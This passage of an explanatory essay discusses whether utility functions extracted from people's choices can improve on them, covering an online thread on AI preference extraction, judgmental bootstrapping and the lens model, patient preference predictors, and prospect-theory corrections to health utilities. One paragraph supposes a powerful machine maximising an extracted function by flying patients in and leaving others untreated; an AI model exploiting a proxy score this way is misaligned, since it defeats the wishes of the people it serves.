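In practice, though, researchers have no guarantee that a function proposed as a standard is finished, so it is sensible to keep testing it against new arguments. A function can also be correct for the cases it covers and leave others undecided. Ann's settled view about patients does not determine how much she should give to schools. Extending it to schools would be extrapolation in the ordinary sense of continuing a line beyond the data, and much of this work may remain after all the corrections are made.

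Some philosophers would reject the choice between descriptive and normative utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that utility functions can represent human preferences, partly because some values are incommensurable (they have no common scale) and partly because people construct their preferences. If Ann only forms a view about foreign patients when somebody asks her, there was no existing preference for a function to describe. A researcher would have to model how she makes up her mind, as the objector recommended.

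The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise a certain kind of expected goodness rather than utility, by which he means a measure of an agent's preferences. On a view like this, even Ann's fully considered utility function would only measure what she prefers, and we would still have to ask whether what she prefers is good.

### How a summary can be more useful than its source

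A function extracted from a person cannot contain more information about her than she does, but it can be easier to use, as an index is easier to search than its book. Ann and Ben's function can be used to divide a budget instantly, even when they are unavailable, while either of them might take an evening to do it. Researchers can also compare two people's functions. One commenter in the thread gave this as the reason for having a framework that can model any agent, since the values of different creatures are hard to compare without a common form.

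These are gains in convenience, but the 2012 proposal needed a function that produces *better* choices than the person makes. By the descriptive standard, the function fails whenever its choices differ from hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes a large body of work on models that aim to fit people's choices better than expected utility does. The more closely such a model fits, the more faithfully it reproduces people's mistakes, and a perfect one would produce only the choices the person was going to make anyway. So a descriptive function can improve on the person's choices only by failing to fit them where she goes wrong. To know that this has happened, we have to know where she goes wrong, and we can't learn that from the quality of the fit.

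An exchange under *How to determine your utility function* shows how easily people overlook this. One reader suggested building a friendly AI, one that acts in people's interests, and having it scan the person's brain. The author replied that the scan would only reveal what the person was going to do next, and that trying to optimise this would be like a falling apple trying to optimise falling. A reader then insisted that an AI would have a bug if it was asked for a utility function and returned a record of behaviour. Another comment distinguished "what do I want?" from "what will I do?" and said that such an AI could presumably answer either. It might, but its builders would first have to tell it what distinguishes a want from a habit.

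A descriptive function can also be useful as evidence. The same author had told readers not to work out their utility functions from their past decisions. A commenter objected that people's existing intuitions may be the best raw material they have, even if they know these intuitions are poor, and the author conceded the point. The author also called it invalid to infer "I want to be timid" from "I'm always timid in social situations". The commenter replied that this is a reasonable first guess, and that we reject it only because we have other reasons to think it false. The commenter's reply seems right. Ten years of donations are good evidence that Ann cares about her neighbours, but weaker evidence that she should count each of them as ten strangers.

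How accurate the function needs to be depends on its use. For prediction, the function for Ann and Ben could hardly be better. If Ann followed it as advice, she would do what she already does. An adviser could help her more by showing her the function, since seeing her own ten-to-one ratio might prompt the same thoughts as her friend's argument.

Using the function to decide on their behalf is much riskier. Suppose a powerful machine maximises it. Treating 15 patients abroad scores 15, but flying 5 of them into town and treating only those 5 scores 50, so the machine will spend hospital money on air fares and leave the other 10 untreated. Neither Ann nor Ben wants this, but nothing in their records rules it out, because nobody offered them the option. A machine that searches every option for the highest score is likely to find problems like this, which seldom arise when a person uses the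 function to compare a few familiar options.

### Other plans in the thread

In the thread, Muehlhauser mentioned two alternatives to his own plan and warned that both might also turn out to be incoherent. In one, a friendly AI would run copies of some humans' minds on a computer and have them reason about their own preferences for a million subjective years. He didn't specify what the AI would then do with their judgments.

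This plan at least starts from the right kind of thing, because an uploaded Ann can hear her friend's argument and accept it, and an uploaded Ben can reject it, without anyone first fitting a function to either of them. But over a million years, boredom or the company of other uploads could change people's minds as much as good arguments do. The uploads' algorithms contain all these responses, and someone has to decide which of them count.

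*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* offers a much simpler test case for such plans, a toy agent whose preferences have some human-like features. It challenges anyone who wants to extract or extrapolate preferences to say what their method would produce for this agent, and whether the result agrees with our intuitions. The agent has no hidden parts, so if people still disagree about what its preferences should be, complete knowledge of an algorithm does not settle the question.

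Muehlhauser's other alternative came from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. As Muehlhauser recalled it, humans supply the utilities, and game theory and decision theory supply a single correct response to them. The objector did not understand "response to utilities", and asked whether these were extracted, descriptive utilities or extrapolated, normative ones. Muehlhauser said he did not know, and that it was like asking what "ought" means. The objector then rewrote Muehlhauser's sentence, replacing the phrase with Lewis Carroll's nonsense word "borogove". Muehlhauser replied that by "values" he meant something like the firing rates of neurons, and by "normative requirements" he meant whatever he would mean if he had solved metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. This answer was candid, but it did not explain how to get from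 firing rates to requirements, which is the whole difficulty.

The objector planned to find a correct method of extracting preferences, one that follows from decision theory and needs no extrapolation afterwards. The method would be formal and automatic, without relying on a human-simplified summary of the brain, and its result would be normative from the start. The objector allowed that coherent extrapolated volition could be one such method, since it seems intended to construct a normative preference from something like an algorithm. The two of them therefore had much the same goal and disagreed mainly about whether a descriptive utility function was a sensible halfway stage.

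However, nobody in the thread explained how decision theory would yield such a method. The four conditions of expected utility theory are not enough. Ann can meet all four both before and after she hears the argument, so they do not determine which of her two rankings the method should return. The objector called Muehlhauser's extrapolation step magic, and the objector's own plan is open to the same complaint until somebody fills in the details.

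### What to ask about an extracted function

The same function predicted Ann's donations perfectly but would have been terrible to give to a powerful machine. Whether an extracted function is more useful than the person's own preferences therefore depends on what it is used for. Predicting someone's choices, advising her and deciding on her behalf are different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

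For advice and decisions, we also need to ask by which standard the function does better than the person, because a close fit can only show that it chooses as the person does. One commenter in the 2012 thread suggested a decision-making app that would take over laborious planning, so that researchers could test directly whether it improved people's lives. This is a good suggestion, but the commenter left open whether to measure the improvement "subjectively or otherwise", and these measures could disagree. For example, an app might make its users richer but less content. We could also judge the choices by their consistency, or by whether the person later approves of them, and each standard could favour a different function.

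It also matters what the extraction discarded. A commenter who wanted to keep the Pavlovian system's preferences along with the model-based ones thought that nearly all the work would come later, and that it was important at the start not to lose track of anything by accident. The researcher can safely leave out Ben's response to his friend's argument because it makes no difference to what he wants, but Ann's response completely changes what she wants. Since the function is the same for both, the researcher can only find out which loss matters by going back to Ann and Ben.

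## Models that judge better than the expert, or answer for a patient who cannot

A function that reproduces all of a person's choices can't improve on any of them, but psychologists have found that a formula fitted to an expert's judgments, without any further information, can be more accurate than the expert. They call this method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name. The finding is probably the best evidence that a purely descriptive model can be more useful than the person it describes.

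### Fitting a formula to a clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. If the centre knew what had happened to its earlier callers, a statistician could fit a formula to those outcomes. Even without such records, a researcher might be able to improve the psychologist's estimates by removing their inconsistency while keeping his way of weighing the evidence. The psychologist is tired on some days and distracted on others, so he would not always give the same estimate for the same case, and this variation can only make his estimates worse.

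To do this, the researcher asks the expert to rate a large number of cases, each described by the same numerical cues, x₁ to xₖ. A standard regression then finds the weights that best reproduce his ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + … + bₖ·xₖ

The formula can now rate new cases in the expert's place. The researcher has not used any information about how the cases turned out.

Goldberg tested the method on a task for which the answers were known. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected results from the MMPI, a personality test that gave 11 scores per patient, for 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. All had been diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Meehl had also asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how psychotic each patient seemed from the test results alone. Many clinicians believed the scores had to be read as a pattern and that adding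 them up would work badly, so this looked like a hard case for a formula that does little more than add.

Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's output with the diagnoses. He measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The clinicians averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases and at most 0.01 worse in the other four.

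A formula might have an unfair advantage on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted formulas to some cases and tested them on the rest. When he used only a tenth of the patients for fitting, the formulas still did better than their clinicians in 72 per cent of comparisons. The advantage varied from place to place. Among 200 patients from one setting, all 29 formulas did better than their clinicians, but in a different sample of 181 patients the typical clinician did better than the typical formula, by 0.20 to 0.13.

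The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small. A simple rule from Goldberg's earlier work, based on five of the scores, reached 0.44. Someone with good records of outcomes should therefore use them, and Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only when they are missing.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg used an equation to work out when a formula will beat its expert. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person sees an outcome only through a set of imperfect cues. The researcher fits one linear formula to the person's judgments and another to the outcomes, using the same cues for both. The accuracy of the person is then

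rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

where:

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, or how closely the best linear formula can predict it from the cues.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, or how closely the judge's own formula reproduces the judgments.
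- C is unmodelled knowledge, the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something relevant that the formula misses, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that is not among them.

A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, so its consistency, Rₛ, is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, so the formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

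Suppose an expert has a matching of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.75, the predictability of the outcome is 0.7, and there is no unmodelled knowledge. Then

accuracy of the expert = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.47

accuracy of the formula = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The formula uses the same cues as the expert and gives them the same weights. It does better by 0.16 only because it applies those weights consistently.

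An expert with unmodelled knowledge can match the formula's accuracy. With these numbers, the second term of the equation is about 0.47 × C, so this happens when C is about 0.33. Goldberg's clinicians had much less of this knowledge, with an average C of 0.08. Removing their inconsistency raised their accuracy by about 0.07, and discarding their unmodelled knowledge lowered it by a little under 0.05, which leaves roughly the gain of 0.03 that he observed.

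Rₛ reflects both noise and the expert's rule, because an expert who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also depart from a linear formula. Goldberg blamed noise because, for many kinds of clinical decision, linear formulas predict an expert's judgments about as well as the expert's own repeated judgments do. His results for the group support this. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings for each patient had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, but a formula fitted to these averages scored only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random variation, so the formula had little left to remove.

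### Errors that the formula keeps

In the example, a formula fitted to the outcomes would have an accuracy of 0.7. The formula fitted to the expert's judgments reaches only 0.63 because the expert gives some cues too much weight and others too little. These errors are systematic, so the regression copies them along with the other regular patterns in the expert's judgments.

Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, found an error of this kind in the data Goldberg had used. Meehl's clinicians gave too much weight to signs of illness compared with signs of health. A formula fitted to one of these clinicians would repeat this error on every patient. Correcting such a bias requires information about the bias itself, as in attempts to adjust people's valuations of health states. Ganzach also found that the same bias had affected the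 patients' actual diagnoses. The standard Goldberg used to measure accuracy therefore contained some of the same mistakes, so a clinician who overrated signs of illness may have looked more accurate than he was.

A model that also predicted when the clinician would be bored or tired would fit his judgments more closely, but it would be no more accurate than he is. The linear formula is more accurate because it is too simple to reproduce the effects of his boredom and tiredness. A researcher who uses it assumes that whatever it can't reproduce in his judgments is a mistake. That assumption is an error model, and the diagnoses show that it was roughly right for Meehl's clinicians.

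### Admissions officers, forecasters and students

Robyn Dawes applied the method to graduate admissions in 1971. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) include his study in their review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. An admissions committee made 111 judgments from files with four cues each, and the faculty later rated how the students performed. The formula fitted to the committee's judgments was more accurate than the committee by 0.06. Faculty can only rate people who enrol, so this comparison can't show how accurate the committee or the formula would have been on rejected applicants.

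Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, later showed how general the effect is by analysing 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. People's average accuracy was 0.55, while formulas fitted to their judgments would have averaged 0.64. Average consistency was 0.80, and average unmodelled knowledge was only 0.05.

These averages probably make the formulas look somewhat better than they are. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the lens model equation, and they warn that only tests on new cases can establish how accurate a formula is. Most of the tasks came from laboratories, where experimenters often make up the cases and give the judge all the relevant cues. Many of those papers gave no value for unmodelled knowledge, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. But when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, their unmodelled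 knowledge averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. This suggests that people who found or assessed their own cues were using information the researchers had left out.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that replacing a person with a formula helped more when the outcome was predictable and the judge was inconsistent, as the equation implies. It helped less when judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task. After the analysis controlled for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues correctly.

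Kaufmann and Wittmann chose studies that were closer to real decisions, and left out those in which people received feedback on their accuracy. Their 35 studies covered 52 tasks, and the formula did better than the people in 42 of them. The average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so the formula may have had no advantage over the experts in these studies. The formulas were as accurate as the four people who forecast temperature and rainfall, two of whom were students.

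Kaufmann and Wittmann obtained a much larger advantage, 0.23, when they corrected for measurement error and other faults in the studies. For the corrections, they used estimates from an earlier review, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. But the corrected figure comes from a smaller group of studies, so we can't compare it directly with the 0.07.

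### Random weights do as well

The regression's success may not depend on recovering a sound set of weights that the expert's fatigue and distraction hide, because formulas with arbitrary weights also do well. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas with random weights, requiring only that each weight be positive. On average, these matched or beat human judges on five tasks. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) puts formulas with random or equal weights in the same class as formulas fitted to a judge, since none of them has the best weights for predicting the outcome.

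Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test in hiring, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in several ways and checked how well each combination predicted the supervisors' ratings. In one test, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights and applied each set to every candidate. In another, they drew new random weights for each candidate.

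| Accuracy in predicting job performance | Financial company (231 candidates) | Retailer, 1980s (195) | Retailer, 1990s (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for all | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

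When Yu and Kuncel applied sets of random weights consistently, 77 per cent of the sets beat the psychologists at the financial company, and all of them beat the psychologists at the retailer. The retailer's psychologists did hardly better than random weights that changed from one candidate to the next.

The comparison may be a little unfair to individual psychologists. More than 20 of them worked on each group of candidates, and Yu and Kuncel did not have enough cases to measure each one's accuracy. If one was strict and another lenient, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist was consistent. The psychologists also supplied the seven ratings that the formulas combined. The results therefore show that they combined information poorly, but give little evidence of how well they gathered it.

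Random weights do so well because the cues mostly point the same way. A candidate who is good at leadership tends to be good at communication too, so it makes little difference which of them counts for more. Take two cues, x and y, measured on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.5. One formula adds them with equal weights, x + y, and another counts the first three times as heavily, 3x + y. The correlation between their totals is

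(4 + 4 × 0.5) / √((2 + 2 × 0.5) × (10 + 6 × 0.5)) = 6 / √39 ≈ 0.96

The two formulas rank almost all candidates the same way, although one of them gives leadership three times as much weight as the other.

This result weakens the case for extraction. If equal weights do about as well as an expert's own, the benefit comes from applying *some* sensible formula consistently. We still need experts to choose the cues and to say whether each one counts for or against, but measuring exactly how they weigh the cues may add little.

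However, we can't assume that the same is true of preferences. When people choose between flats or medical treatments, the options that are better in one way are often worse in another, because anything worse in every way drops out early. Suppose x is the size of a flat and y is how cheap it is, and the correlation between them is −0.8. The same calculation then gives

(4 − 4 × 0.8) / √((2 − 2 × 0.8) × (10 − 6 × 0.8)) = 0.8 / √2.08 ≈ 0.55

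Someone who cares three times as much about size as about price would now often disagree with the equal-weights formula, so we need to know her weights to choose a flat for her.

### What the expert might notice

Defenders of expert judgment reply that experts notice things that no formula includes. Meehl called these "broken-leg" cues, because an otherwise reliable prediction that a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema is worthless if he has just broken his leg. In hiring, the cue might be alarming behaviour that should outweigh good scores.

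Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who spots such a fact will do better than the formula in that case. But these facts are rare by definition, and people tend to see them where they don't exist, partly because a red flag makes a compelling story. The psychologists in their study may have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings captured, but they still did worse overall than random weights applied consistently.

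An early experiment shows that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even when the formula has the wrong form. Goldberg reports that Yntema and Torgerson trained people in 1961 to judge objects by their size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. After repeated practice on all 180 combinations, one person reached an accuracy of 0.84. A linear formula fitted to that person's judgments reached 0.89, although no linear formula could express the actual rule. The person had partly learned the interactions between the features, but the formula gained more accuracy by being consistent than it lost by leaving those interactions out.

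Yu and Kuncel would rather support experts than replace them, because both candidates and employers tend to dislike decisions made by formula. For example, an employer could show experts the weights that best describe their past judgments, or average the ratings of several experts. In Goldberg's study, averaging helped more than modelling, but it requires a group of experts to judge every case.

### Preferences have no outcome to check against

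Every study described so far compares judgments with an outcome outside the judge, such as a diagnosis or a supervisor's rating. The terms G, Rₑ and C in the lens model equation all depend on that outcome. A person's preferences have no such outcome to be compared with. If a formula derived from a woman's preferences ranks one flat highest and she chooses another, no later event will show which one she ought to have preferred.

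Suppose Ann, who counts one patient in her own town as much as ten abroad, is less consistent than that, and counts a neighbour as eight strangers on some days and as twelve on others. A formula fitted to her donations would use ten every day. We could measure how much more consistent it was than Ann, but we could not say that its choices were more *accurate* without first deciding what they should be accurate about.

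A researcher could treat Ann's later endorsement as the outcome. They could collect the cases in which Ann and the formula disagreed, and ask her some weeks later which choice she thinks is better, without telling her which was hers. If she usually picked the formula's choice, we would have some reason to say that the formula expressed her preferences better than her own choices did. The argument from noise would then apply here too. If she has a stable view and her daily choices vary randomly around it, a formula fitted to many of her choices will be closer to that view than most of the individual choices are.

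This assumes that the variation is noise. Ann may give more to her neighbours on some days because she has just visited the local hospital and seen how short of money it is. A researcher who leaves the visit out of the model will treat what Ann regards as a good reason as noise. Goldberg could have detected such a mistake from the diagnoses, because the clinicians would have been more accurate than their formulas, but a researcher studying Ann could detect it only from her own later opinion.

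Ann's later opinion may also share the error in the choices it is supposed to check, much as the bias Ganzach found affected both the clinicians' judgments and the diagnoses. If she has never thought about why distance should matter, she will probably endorse the ten-to-one ratio when a researcher asks about it. Bootstrapping would only make her follow that ratio more consistently.

### When the person can't answer

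Goldberg mentioned that models also free the expert to do something else once he has supplied the judgments for a formula. If his time is scarce, the formula can be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate than he is. This argument for using a formula is stronger when the person can't be consulted at all.

Suppose a woman is unconscious after a stroke, and her doctors need to know whether to keep her on a ventilator. She has left no instructions. In many places, whoever decides for her is supposed to choose what she would have chosen, a standard bioethicists call substituted judgment. That person is usually a relative, who may never have discussed the question with her and may find it hard to separate her wishes from their own.

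Bioethicists have proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from facts such as her age and diagnosis, and from data on what similar people say they would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which would adapt a language model to the individual patient using material such as her writing and her earlier medical decisions.

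Either kind of predictor is meant to be a purely descriptive model. It aims at what the patient would choose, whether or not that choice would be wise. If she could speak, there would be no reason to prefer the prediction to her answer. Since she can't, we have to compare the prediction with her relative's guess. If daughters guessed right for 65 out of 100 such patients and a predictor for 75, doctors who relied on the predictor would follow the wishes of ten more patients, even though it was wrong about a quarter of them. (These numbers are invented to show the comparison.)

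The lens model suggests that a daughter may be less consistent than a predictor, because she is frightened and has never made such a decision before, but may also know a great deal that the predictor does not. If her mother once watched a friend spend months on a ventilator and said that she would never accept it, that remark should outweigh any statistics about women of her age. A personalised predictor could take the remark into account only if her mother had written it down. It may therefore be better to give the daughter the prediction as one piece of evidence than to let it replace her.

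Average accuracy can also hide which patients a predictor gets wrong. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients in this condition would refuse the ventilator. A predictor that answers "refuse" for everyone is right about those 80 and wrong about all 20 who would want to be kept alive. Wrongly withholding treatment is also the more serious mistake, since doctors can usually withdraw a treatment later but can't revive a patient who has died without it. Karelaia and Hogarth make a related point about the lens model, which treats errors in both directions as equally bad.

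Researchers can test a predictor only on people who are able to answer, for example by asking volunteers what they would want after a stroke and comparing their answers with the predictions. These answers give the predictor an outcome to match, which Ann's formula lacked, but the volunteers are only imagining the stroke. People may adapt to illness in ways they did not expect, or find it worse than they feared, so a predictor that matched every volunteer's answer could still be wrong about what the same people would want as patients.

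### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Using even a very accurate predictor does not necessarily respect the patient's autonomy, her right to run her own life. Supporters argue that substituted judgment is meant to give her the treatment she would have chosen. On this view, a better prediction serves her autonomy better, and we should object to its statistical origin no more than we would to a relative's lucky guess.

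Critics reply that autonomy is about making decisions, and a prediction isn't one. If a waiter guesses what a customer wants and brings it before she has seen the menu, she may get the right meal, but she hasn't chosen it. A predictor based on what similar people want may also give the right answer for reasons that aren't the patient's own. If a patient would refuse a ventilator because of her religion, and the predictor says she would refuse because of her age, doctors who followed the prediction would be following her wishes only by coincidence.

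The personalised version partly answers this objection, because it relies on evidence about her own values. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation in her style whether or not she would have reasoned that way, and her family may find that explanation hard to resist. The first part of the critics' objection also remains, since she still hasn't decided anything.

The objection applies equally to relatives, though. When a daughter guesses what her mother would want, her mother has not decided either, so the objection alone can't show that the daughter's guess is better. It might be better because many people care about who decides for them as well as what is decided. A woman may prefer her daughter to choose, even if her daughter is more likely to get it wrong, because she trusts her or wants her to have a say.

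Doctors could respect that preference by asking people in advance whether they would want a predictor used, what it should be allowed to read, and who should make the final decision if it disagrees with their family. If a patient had agreed to its use, doctors who used the predictor would be carrying out her own decision about how others should decide for her. If she had never been asked, they would have to predict her answers to those questions too.

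## Health valuations corrected for known biases

A formula fitted to someone's judgments reproduces their systematic errors, as does a predictor fitted to what patients say they want. Some health economists have tried to remove these errors from people's answers about illness, using psychologists' measurements of how people respond to risk.

They need those answers because health services with limited budgets have to compare very different treatments. One drug might give people with heart failure two more years of life, while a new hip relieves pain for twenty years without lengthening life. Health economists compare the two in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a worse state counts as the utility of that state, usually a number between 0 for death and 1 for full health. If living with heart failure has a utility of 0.7, the drug is worth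 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 QALYs. If living with a painful hip has a utility of 0.8, the operation is worth 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4 QALYs.

### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

The standard gamble finds these utilities by asking people about risks. An interviewer describes an illness, such as arthritis, and offers a choice between living with it permanently and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and otherwise kills the person. The interviewer changes p until the person finds the two options equally good. The expected utility of the treatment is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of arthritis is also p. The earlier example applied the same method to money and gave 400 dollars a utility of 0.5.

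The time trade-off involves no probabilities. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, 40 years with arthritis. If the answer is 32, the utility of arthritis is 32/40 = 0.8. This assumes every year of life is worth the same, but many people care more about the next few years than about distant ones. One correction raises the fraction to a power r, which the researcher estimates from the person's choices between lengths of life. If r is also 0.8, the corrected utility is 0.8^0.8 ≈ 0.84.

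The standard gamble and the time trade-off usually give different numbers for the same illness, though they should give the same one. *The construction of health state utilities* (van Osch, 2007) describes a study in which 45 healthy people valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both methods. The analysis left out two of them, one of whom refused on religious grounds to gamble with years of life. The standard gamble gave a higher average than the time trade-off for every state. Adjusting the time trade-off for the lower value of distant years hardly changed its results. Different versions of the questions about risk also give different results. In 2005 José Luis Pinto-Prades and José María Abellán-Perpiñán found that the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on how they asked.

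A range that wide could determine whether a health service pays for a treatment. Relieving the illness for ten years is worth 2 QALYs if the utility is 0.80, and 5.2 if it is 0.48.

### Removing loss aversion and probability weighting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a *reference point*. The theory also includes *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains (λ = 2.25).

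The theory's other main ingredient is *probability weighting*. People respond too strongly to small probabilities and too weakly to large ones, as if each probability p were a different number w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, people respond to a 0.90 chance of a gain as if it were 0.71, and to a 0.10 chance of a loss as if it were 0.17.

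Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed using prospect theory to correct health utilities. They assumed that prospect theory describes people's answers and that expected utility is the right rule for decisions. An analyst should therefore find the utilities that explain the answers under prospect theory, discard loss aversion and probability weighting, and put the remaining utilities into the expected utility formula.

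Suppose a patient with chronic pain says that she would be indifferent between her pain and a treatment with a 0.90 chance of full health and a 0.10 chance of death. Without a correction, the utility of her pain is 0.90. Now let u be its corrected utility, and take the pain as her reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, and death is a loss of u. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

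w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Here w⁺ is the weighting for gains and w⁻ the weighting for losses. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)) = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65

Neither effect alone would lower the utility this far. Correcting only for loss aversion gives 0.80, and correcting only for probability weighting gives 0.81.

A surgeon can now offer her an operation that cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent, so its expected utility is 0.80. She should refuse if her pain has a utility of 0.90, but accept if it has the corrected utility of 0.65. An adviser who trusts the correction would therefore have to recommend the operation, even though she has already said that she would not accept a risk of death above 10 per cent and the prospect theory model also predicts that she will refuse.

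The correction also affects patients who never face such a choice. If a health service lowers the utility of chronic pain from 0.90 to 0.65, the value of curing someone's pain for ten years rises from 1 QALY to 3.5. But the value of keeping someone in chronic pain alive for ten years falls from 9 QALYs to 6.5, so these patients could find it harder to get life-prolonging treatment.

### The reference point

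Bleichrodt and colleagues were trying to explain why two versions of the gamble give inconsistent answers. In the standard gamble, the interviewer fixes the illness and the person supplies a probability. In *certainty equivalence*, the interviewer fixes the probability and the person names a state of health they consider as good as the gamble. Someone who gives 0.90 for chronic pain in the first version should name chronic pain, or something equally bad, when the interviewer starts from a 0.90 gamble in the second, but people usually name a better state.

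Loss aversion can explain this. In the standard gamble the illness is certain, so people take it as their starting point and see death as a loss. When they have to name a state themselves, they have no fixed illness to start from, and they see everything in the gamble as a gain compared with death. With the same parameters as before, our patient would name a state with a utility of w⁺(0.90) = 0.71, which is better than her pain, with its utility of 0.65.

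But the calculation depends on knowing which reference point a person has in mind, and the interviewer can't observe it. Van Osch gives formulas for three possibilities, and they lead to different advice about the operation:

| What she compares the outcomes with | Utility of her pain | Advice on a 20 per cent risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Full health, so pain and death are both losses | 0.83 | Refuse |
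| Death, so pain and full health are both gains | 0.71 | Accept |
| Her pain, so full health is a gain and death a loss | 0.65 | Accept |

Van Osch favours the last row. The illness stays fixed during the standard gamble, and the interviewers in the arthritis study told people to imagine it as their present state. Death within a week is so far from a healthy person's situation that few people would use it as their reference point. These arguments are reasonable, but van Osch also says that little is known about how people settle on a reference point.

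The size of the correction is also uncertain for any one patient. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from choices between gambles for money, and λ = 2.25 describes a typical participant. With the same probability weighting, the advice changes from refusing to accepting when λ rises above about 1.05, so a patient with almost no loss aversion would get different advice from a typical one. Van Osch recommends measuring each person's own parameters where possible, but says they are hard to measure.

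### Agreement between corrected methods

The main evidence for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that it removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and certainty equivalence. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested it on the standard gamble and the time trade-off. They measured loss aversion and probability weighting in choices about years of life, instead of using values from gambles for money, and found substantial levels of both. The two methods gave significantly different utilities before correction, but afterwards no health state showed a significant difference.

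This is good evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting cause much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the corrected numbers are right, because two methods can agree and still share an error. In the arthritis study, the standard gamble came closest to the time trade-off when van Osch assumed that people saw every outcome as a gain. Yet van Osch argued that this agreement was misleading because the time trade-off was too high. Someone who imagines having arthritis for 40 years sees giving up years as a loss, and so gives up too few. People also pay more attention to the quantity they answer in, here years, which makes them even more reluctant to give years up. Van Osch therefore preferred the correction that took the illness as the reference point, although it gave utilities well below those from the time trade-off.

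Van Osch could not choose between these corrections by checking them against the true utility of arthritis. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, quotes Bleichrodt and colleagues' admission that "there is no gold standard for utility". Health economists can only compare one set of answers with another, whereas Goldberg could compare his formulas with diagnoses. Lipman and colleagues also said that their corrected values needed further validation.

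Some economists also doubt that prospect theory describes people's choices well enough for this purpose. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout conclude from their experiments that the modern version of the theory needs to explain the data much better than it does. If the theory describes a patient badly, correcting her answers for its two biases could make them less accurate.

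### Whether the patient should have the operation

The best argument for overruling the patient is that she may misperceive the risk. If she would accept a 10 per cent risk only because it feels like 17 per cent, she seems to be making a factual mistake, and a good adviser would correct it. However, as Sugden points out, participants in many of the experiments behind these estimates were shown the exact probabilities. According to prospect theory, they chose *as if* a 10 per cent probability were larger, but they may have understood the risk perfectly well and given it extra importance.

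Loss aversion is easier to dismiss when it depends only on wording. In Sugden's example, a prize winner chooses between 100 euros for certain and an even chance of 250 euros. The winner can see both options as gains, or can feel already 100 euros richer and at risk of losing it. The second view makes the gamble less attractive, although the money is the same. Bleichrodt and colleagues intended their correction for cases like this, where only the framing separates gains from losses.

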